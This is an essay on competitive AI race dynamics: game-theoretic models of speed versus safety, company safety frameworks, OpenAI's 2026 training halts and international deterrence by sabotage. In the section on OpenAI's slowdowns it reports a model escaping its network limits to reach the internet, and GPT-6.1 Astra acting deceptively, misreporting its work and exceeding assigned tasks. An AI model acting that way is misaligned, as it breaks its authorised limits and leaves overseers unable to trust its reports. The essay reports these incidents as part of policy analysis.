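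In most later models, more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This is because, as Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

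In the same model, giving each competitor more resources can lower the risk when there are few competitors, because some of the extra goes into safety. Chip controls that limit a rival's computing power may therefore also reduce its safety work. However, the model's players are firms, and a state afraid of losing a war might put all the extra resources into speed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between AI companies in which the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. These figures suggest that going from two companies to three could raise the risk much more than going from four to five. They are not a forecast of the actual danger, because Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and then set the strength of competition so that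 three companies would race at the assumed speed.

The United States and China each have several leading companies, so the race between them has more than two competitors. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which could equally mean a single national project or an international one. Merging the American companies would end the rivalry among them, but it could also make China more afraid of losing, and that fear counts as enmity in the formula.

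### Knowing how far the rival has got

In the table, risk also rises as the teams learn more. A team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Once it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that learn they are evenly matched can push each other toward taking no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard and suggest that in some circumstances teams should keep what they know secret.

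Their result depends on high enmity. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each of two teams knows only its own capability and 67 percent if both capabilities are public. The risk is still lowest, at 50 percent, when neither team knows either capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that state, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. American and Chinese companies now compare their models on the same public tests, so it would be hard for them to return to that state.

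Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model luck matters too, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much. If k is a country's capability minus its safety, country i beats country j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not enmity. Suppose country i is ahead by 0.3 in k. It wins 57 percent of the time when m is 1 and 95 percent of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the result is the 2013 model.

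More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, but they sacrifice safety to win when they learn they are close. In one set of simulations with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6.

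Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Proof of how few missiles the Soviets had might have prevented that rush. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, set off the space race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they do not show how often governments behave this way.

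Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the atomic bomb is less convincing. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this change to rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then.

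It is unclear how decisive a race to superintelligence would be, meaning how much a lead, rather than luck, would determine the winner. Decisiveness is probably high when a technology builds on an existing one and low when researchers still need to find an idea that works. If today's methods lead straight to superintelligence, and especially if an intelligence explosion turns months of lead into an enormous advantage, decisiveness is high and publishing each side's progress could be dangerous. However, governments act on how decisive they believe the race is. A president who says that "whoever wins AI wins" may cut safety for a small lead even if the outcome depends mostly on luck.

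Information looks much more useful when the players can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. If a firm can hide its newest models for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so each firm has more reason to abandon a slowdown. Secrecy can't have this effect in the 2013 model, where each team chooses its safety level only once and there is no slowdown to abandon. Learning that a rival is close may therefore be harmful if both countries will race anyway, but countries trying to slow down together would need that information.

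Sharing discoveries is different from revealing how advanced a country is. In Gan's model, if every company published all its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing everything would also wipe out the American lead, so the idea appeals mainly to people who don't think the lead is worth keeping.

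### A follower that gambles

In the 2013 model, a larger lead never makes the race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that it can, because the country that is behind may still use its technology.

Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. Knowledge has three levels, and at the top level the technology is perfectly safe and always works. In each period a state may wait to learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A win is worth 0, a loss −e and a disaster −1, which are the 2013 payoffs, each minus 1.

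If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is unlikely to work, the follower waits. If enmity is high and the technology has a decent chance of working, the follower deploys it despite the risk. In one numerical example from a paper by Stafford and colleagues, a follower that deploys its best technology has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster on each attempt. Once it has caught up with the leader, it can deploy something equally capable with a risk of only 1 percent, so the overall danger falls. The paper compares the follower to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. A follower with no chance of winning gives up, and the race is often safest then.

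If this is right, a wider American lead could raise the risk before it lowers it. Chinese companies are about seven months behind and can probably build anything American companies could build last spring. China is therefore a capable follower, and export controls may frustrate it. A lead of several years might persuade Beijing to stop competing, but the United States has no obvious way to get one. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to discourage both states from deploying the technology, than to help the follower catch up.

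The main question is whether a follower could deploy a dangerous system before the leader had won. If the first superintelligence gave its owner enough power to stop all others, the follower's recklessness would matter only as a threat to the leader, as in the 2013 model. If a weaker system can already cause a catastrophe, both countries' precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model this case and find that safety falls as the loser's share of responsibility for it grows, because each country gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. When neither country knows its capability and enmity is 1, sharing responsibility equally can halve the safety each chooses.

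Researchers have also modeled governments that care less about a disaster, as they suspect autocracies do. In their model, a democracy racing against such a government chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. Amodei's claim that Chinese projects are more careless than American ones is an argument for beating them. But if it is true, it also means American companies will be less careful in a race with China than they would be otherwise.

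There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more but increased the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

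Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe moves. The results about rivalry come from analyses that the researchers added afterward. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one, and this result held across the analyses. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both. The experiment gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, and weaker support to the idea that falling behind makes a rival take more risks.

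### When sharing safety research helps

Stafford and colleagues show how sharing safety research between rivals, which Rendall and colleagues hope for, could backfire. A state that has held back from using a dangerous technology may start using it once it becomes somewhat safer. This is risk compensation, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster.

In one example with low enmity (0.3), both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage if each deployment has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the follower waits. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the follower catches up, both deploy the weaker version. Research that cut the chance of disaster per deployment from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the total risk, because both states would start deploying the most powerful version. Research that cut it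 almost to zero would lower the total risk.

Sharing safety research is most clearly useful when the rival would deploy the technology anyway. Bitter enemies are more likely to do that than moderate rivals, so a modest safety discovery may do more good when shared with an enemy. For moderate rivals, Stafford and colleagues suggest waiting to share until the research makes a large difference, or working on the safety of a less powerful version that states could use instead. If China and the United States are already deploying their best systems as fast as they can build them, they are showing little restraint that shared safety research could weaken.

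Gan finds a milder form of risk compensation. If safety research produces knowledge 25 percent faster and the companies don't change their pace, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies respond by putting more computing power into capabilities, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain, so most of the reduction in risk remains.

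The 2013 model can also be extended to cover a leader that keeps safety research to itself. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.6, so the risk is 67 percent. A discovery then halves the speed that a country gives up for each unit of safety. If both countries have it, the risk falls to 33 percent. If only the leader has it, the risk falls to zero, because the follower would still have to drop most of its precautions to win. Sharing the discovery makes it easier for the follower to win safely, which makes competing more attractive.

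The case for keeping safety research secret disappears at enmity 1, where sharing it does not change the risk. The case is also much weaker if the follower might deploy first through luck or theft, because the follower's system would then lack the safety improvement. The US government could have a reason to withhold safety research from China if it were certain of staying ahead, but would want China to have it if the US might lose.

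A leader can also offer to share other discoveries if the follower gives up one dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) analyze this pact in *The IAEA Solution*. It can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side loses something if it ends. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is moderate.

### What the assumptions leave out

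Most of these models assume that a developer can directly choose how safe it is. In the 2013 model, a team that chooses s = 0.9 has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster and knows it. AI companies can't measure their safety that way, and systems that recognize when they are being tested make it even harder to measure. An overconfident leader could use its whole lead for precautions and still be far less safe than it thinks.

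Safety knowledge also takes time to build up, but the 2013 model does not represent time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes learning over time, but at a fixed rate that is the same for both players. In reality, a country could speed up this learning by spending more on it. AI systems might also do much of the research themselves, which would strengthen the case for saving a lead until late in the race.

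The 2013 model also takes capability and enmity as given, although theft and distillation can shrink a lead and diplomacy can change enmity. Everyone in that model has to race, whereas some newer models, including *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), let states pause altogether, which is sometimes in a state's own interest.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out catastrophes other than AI accidents. It counts every safe win as a success, even if the winner uses its AI to set up a permanent tyranny. It includes the loser's dislike of that outcome only as enmity and omits the harm to everyone else. It also doesn't allow the follower to attack the leader's data centers or start a war before the race is over. A lead large enough to bring the risk of an AI accident to zero in this model could still frighten a nuclear-armed rival into attacking.

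## What companies and governments have done under competitive pressure

In the formal models, a developer with a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. The leading AI companies have had close rivals for several years, so their conduct partly tests that prediction. American companies compete with one another for customers and investment, and together they compete with China. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would directly ease only the rivalry with China. If most of the harm comes from competition among American companies, an American law could undo much of it without China's consent.

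### Safety promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High model makes existing dangers much worse, for instance by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates new kinds of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. But if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

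Under these conditions OpenAI could weaken its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer's, but not all the way. A competitor's carelessness is a better reason to loosen safeguards against misuse than safeguards against loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help from a badly guarded model, guarding a second one more tightly may prevent little. But a model that pursues unintended aims is dangerous regardless of how many others exist or how careless their developers are.

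OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* classed the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity and said the model needed stronger safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is rewriting the framework, so the competitor clause may change.

Anthropic has gone further in making its promises conditional. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists some precautions that Anthropic expects to take regardless of what others do. The more ambitious ones are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

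The policy still contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic will then hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that case. Anthropic will then hold back until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

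Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the case in which the formal models predict the least safety. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It added that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

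Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy partly for reasons other than competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered very expensive precautions or even a pause. The old policy was also a weaker promise than many people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

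Both companies' clauses apply to competitors in any country. In early 2026 the developers closest to Anthropic were American, so domestic rivalry probably contributed more to its change of policy than rivalry with China. A law binding every leading American company would remove much of the reason for the change, but might not remove all of it, depending on what "soon" means. If a Chinese company seven months behind will "soon" have a highly capable model, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply unless that company was careful too. An agreement with Beijing could then determine whether the promises applied.

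### Shorter tests and departures

In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 (March 2023). Johannes Heidecke, who ran the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation can shorten a review without making it worse, because software can run many tests faster than people can. But it would probably save less time on the slower checks that OpenAI's framework also provides for, such as biological laboratory studies and tests by outside experts.

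If OpenAI did hurry, the cause was more likely commercial competition than rivalry with China, since most competing products were American. Rivalry with China may have contributed by 2025, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry that January with its R1 model. An agreement between states would have helped only if it set a minimum testing period that each government then imposed on its own companies.

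Some researchers have left companies over their priorities. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to new products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Both complaints point to commercial pressure. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and argued that the leading companies were doing too little about it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Such people know things that outsiders do not, but employees satisfied with their company's safety work rarely make news by saying so, which makes it hard to tell how widely others share these complaints.

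### When OpenAI slowed down

In 2026 OpenAI slowed its work several times while its competitors kept going. The first slowdown followed the Hugging Face incident in July. By August, OpenAI also suspected that Astra might be Critical. It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

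Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring a model added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run it. OpenAI expected staff to pause any activity that raised a serious alarm if they could not rule the alarm out within 30 minutes. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

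These steps partly fulfilled OpenAI's promise in the 2025 framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some of the work on Astra before it was sure the model was Critical, so the written policy may have had some effect even in a competitive market.

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

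Eight days after that incident, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version that it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and that it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorization and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which customers want, so OpenAI was holding back something it could have sold.

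The two halts in training add up to 25 days. On Epoch's scores from late 2025, less than three months of progress separated the leading American companies, so 25 days could matter a good deal to a company's place among them. They matter much less against a seven-month lead over China. The actual loss of progress may have been smaller, because the August pause did not cover all research, or larger, because the biggest run stayed on hold. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month, so the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have set the company back by weeks rather than a whole generation of models.

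The two halts are good evidence that competition does not make restraint impossible, but weaker evidence that it does no harm. Both followed security failures, and OpenAI was under growing pressure to respond. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before AI executives met Trump at the White House. Some of the model's faults would also have been obvious to customers, who do not want an assistant that misreports its work. A harder test of restraint would be a model that pleases customers and shows signs of danger only in research experiments.

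OpenAI did all of this without an agreement between states. An agreement might have led it to pause for longer, but American competitors were the more immediate concern. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes the risk that one company will speed up while another slows down. Anthropic took the same risk with its short waiting period and its delay to one training run.

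OpenAI has since asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, warn that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. They want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their AI passes agreed levels of capability, but they have not decided where to set the first level.

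In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is evidence that many people inside the companies take the danger seriously, and it suggests that they doubted their employers could deal with it alone. They probably also thought that rules for American companies would not be enough, since they asked for an international effort.

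### How careful Chinese developers are

Part of the case for an American lead is that Chinese developers would take greater risks. ChinaTalk's evidence that they rush out their best models is how soon they release a model after finishing it. Releasing quickly leaves less time to test the finished model, but a company months behind the frontier also has less reason to wait, because each month of delay makes its model less attractive to customers. It can also argue that its model adds little danger when stronger ones are already on sale. OpenAI's competitor clause is based on similar reasoning, and a Chinese company could use this argument to justify almost every release.

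The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, failed. Grades varied widely among the American companies, from a C+ for Anthropic, the highest overall, to a D each for Meta and xAI. The grades depended partly on what companies publish about their safety policies, and the institute acknowledged that Chinese companies rely less on such policies because the state already regulates them.

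China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. No American federal law required anything similar at the time. But the Chinese rules mostly cover forbidden content, some of it political, so a model could satisfy them and still be badly aligned.

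Chinese companies compete with one another as well as with American companies, and both rivalries could explain hurried releases in China. An agreement requiring both countries to test models before release could address this directly, provided the tests covered loss of control. An American law could affect Chinese releases only indirectly, by delaying the American models that Chinese companies copy.

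### How American officials use China

Competition with China is a standard argument in Washington against regulating AI. Trump has claimed that stronger rules could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The White House presented the plan described in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* as a way to win the race, but some of its measures affect far more than the development of superintelligence. The government would consider a state's approach to AI when awarding funding, and would review past actions by the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

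*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, which anyone can download and modify. According to Leavy, Amodei's plan threatens both routes, because no one can withdraw an open-weight model after release. Users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

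If American companies lost customers to China's Qwen models, the United States would lose money and influence, but China would not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Competing for those customers could also reduce safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants more American open-source models to counter China, but users can often remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. Rivalry with China pushes American companies, for largely commercial reasons, toward releasing models they could not recall.

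Some opponents of AI rules apply the argument about competition with China selectively. David Sacks has said that warnings about AI are "becoming a panic" and that companies should manage the risks themselves. Although he is concerned about the American lead, he favored looser limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who dismisses talk of extinction as "doomsday narratives", has an interest in selling more chips. Their fear of China may be sincere, but these facts suggest it is not their only reason for opposing rules.

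An agreement with Beijing would persuade some opponents of stricter AI rules more than others. Trump has called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and praised the economic benefits of the AI boom. Someone who believes that would have little reason to want stricter rules even if China agreed to the same ones. The agreement would matter more to people like Amodei, who already want rules but ask for less because they fear falling behind China.

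### What governments ask of companies

The same president who rejects regulation has asked companies for voluntary controls. On 29 September 2026 he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. The companies promise four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes:

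- monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including checks for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and for unintended hacking
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports

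The four layers don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop or a minimum period of testing. They would require money and attention but not necessarily much time, which may be why a president who wants to win the race could sign them. At the same event, he said there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. The Accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

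The Accord mainly addresses rivalry among American companies, since each signatory now knows that several of its competitors have made the same promises. No Chinese developer signed it, and the United States needed no agreement with China to arrange it. Its weakness is that a company tempted to cut corners still cannot be sure that the others will keep their promises.

The US government already does some testing of AI models. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organizations to test Astra's hacking abilities before releasing it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*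 (2026).

In August the White House met the leading companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, but it has kept the rules private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers are unhappy about this. Private rules do little to ease a race, because a company cannot easily check that its competitors are following rules it may not have seen.

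Britain has spent more on government testing of AI than its small share of the industry would suggest. It set up its Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute, with £100 million in 2023. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that later became the Commerce Department's center. The two sums are not directly comparable because the British money covered more than one year. Still, an American government that considers AI vital to national security could have spent more on testing it without China's agreement, and better testing need not slow American companies much.

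Some AI rules have become law despite the argument that regulation would help China catch up. OpenAI has published a document explaining how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice attached to the European Union's AI Act. Companies have continued to develop frontier models under these rules, but that alone doesn't show that stricter rules would be no more burdensome.

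### The missing comparison group

Researchers can't easily measure how much competition reduces safety, because every frontier developer has competitors and there is no company without rivals to compare them with. OpenAI once halted training for 25 days. If it would have stopped for three months without rivals, competition did a great deal of harm even in the case that seems to be the strongest evidence that it doesn't. The shorter reviews reported in 2025 seem to show that competition reduces safety, but OpenAI might have automated its tests and finished them sooner even without rivals.

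Comparing the same company at different dates does not solve this. As competition became fiercer between 2023 and 2026, models also became more capable and did more alarming things, which gave companies new reasons to be careful even as their rivals pressed them to hurry. The public record is also uneven, because a company can take credit for shelving a model but has reason not to disclose that it skipped a test.

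Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how long they tested each model, how much computing power and staff they gave to safety, and when they decided to release it. Researchers could then check whether tests became shorter after a competitor's launch. If tests became shorter after American launches but not Chinese ones, commercial rivalry would be the more likely cause and a domestic law the more promising remedy. The case for an agreement with Beijing would be stronger if Chinese launches had the same effect. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let in could collect these figures, if the companies let them publish the results.

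## Sabotage, preventive attack and war during a race

A country losing a race to superintelligence can cut corners to catch up, as the formal models assume, but it can also attack the leader. It would have reason to attack if it expected the leader's finished superintelligence to leave it defenseless and thought attacking now was less dangerous than waiting, even if it did not want the leader's territory.

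### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take two premises from people who want the United States to race and ask what those premises imply for its rivals. They do not try to show that either premise is true.

The first premise is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or see it coming and interfere. ASI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since the United States could not freely coerce a country that could still destroy American cities.

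The second premise is that governments understand this and care most about survival. Advocates usually present racing as self-defense, arguing that the United States must get ASI first because it would not be safe if a rival had it.

China can reason in the same way. If both premises hold, a Chinese government that sees an American project nearing completion expects to lose its independence. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Beijing might think that a limited attack on data centers and chip factories could end the American lead without starting an all-out war. Beijing could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, but it would have to act before the ASI existed.

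Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without the danger of Chinese sabotage or attack. China might not realize how much ASI matters, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its project, but electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Finally, China might believe it could still win, and so prefer competing to fighting, but that requires a race so close that the leader could not spend months on safety without losing its lead.

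If China can steal American models, it can keep up without using force, but the American lead is then worth little. If better security stops the theft, China has more reason to use force. Security strong enough to preserve the lead for alignment work could therefore also make an attack more likely.

The first premise also makes loss of control more dangerous, because an uncontrolled ASI could defeat a superpower's armed forces. A sudden leap in capability would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer joint restraint but each will race if it expects the other to.

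Their argument shows that the usual reasons for racing also give a rival reasons to attack, but not that the rival would attack, because a government that puts survival first must also fear nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman compare risks in a similar way for the decision to build ASI. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI will still build it if holding back means a 20 percent chance that a rival builds one.

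### How doubt changes the decision

The decision to attack can be put in the same terms. Suppose a government considers domination and a ruinous war equally bad. Let p be the chance that it ends up dominated if it does nothing, s the chance that an attack stops the rival's project for good, and w the chance that the attack starts a ruinous war. If it attacks, the chance of disaster is w + (1 − w)(1 − s)p. Attacking is the smaller risk when

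p > w / (w + s − ws).

For illustration, if a missile strike had a 50 percent chance of stopping the project for good and a 10 percent chance of starting a ruinous war, it would be the smaller risk if p were above 18 percent. If the strike would probably only delay the project, so that the chance of stopping it for good was 10 percent, p would have to be above 53 percent.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things a rival may be uncertain about: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Beijing gives each of these a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the probability of all three (p) is 73 percent and a preventive strike looks worthwhile. At 50 percent each, p is 12.5 percent and a strike looks too dangerous.

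Moderate doubt can therefore prevent a missile strike, but it does much less to prevent sabotage. A cyberattack with a 30 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of starting a ruinous war is less risky than doing nothing once p is above about 3 percent, so a government that thought American domination unlikely would still have reason to try it.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower p by demonstrating restraint. For instance, it could make public promises that it would suffer for breaking, or build respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. They admit that this is hard, because a promise that binds a country today may mean little once it has overwhelming power, and future leaders may not share the intentions of those who made it. Reassurance is more feasible if rivals already have doubts or expect any American advantage to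 be temporary.

Other American statements could make such promises harder to believe. In 2024 Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance they enjoyed after the Soviet Union fell. Amodei runs a private company, but Beijing may not distinguish much between his views and the US government's. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by a private company, as a sign of American state power. Even if American intentions were good, an American ASI that escaped control would threaten China too.

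### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state does not try to dominate others through ASI because it expects them to disable its project before it succeeds.

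Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of possible attacks, each more severe than the last. Spies first find out what an AI project is doing. Hackers or insiders then quietly damage its data, models or chips, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power plants and cooling systems, missile strikes on data centers and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

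In their view, MAIM already exists because attacking a data center is much easier than defending it. No one can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another which acts would provoke which response, put large data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify the data centers. They model this last measure on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. States would also admit inspectors, who could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The standoff is supposed to postpone superintelligence while governments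 develop better ways to check on one another.

MAIM is thus partly an alternative to both racing and a treaty, because each state holds back out of fear of sabotage, without signing anything. But the more MAIM depends on inspections and promises, the more it resembles a treaty.

### Whether the threat would work

Several critics doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published an essay in April 2025 titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, described how MAIM would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

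A country caught building ASI might lose only some data centers and a few months' work, far less than the cities it could expect to lose by launching a nuclear war. If it thinks it has a fair chance of escaping notice, it may therefore try to build ASI, and try again after each failure.

Its rivals would also have to notice in time. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. Spying would show a foreign government what the researchers were doing, but the researchers themselves may not know how close they are to superintelligence.

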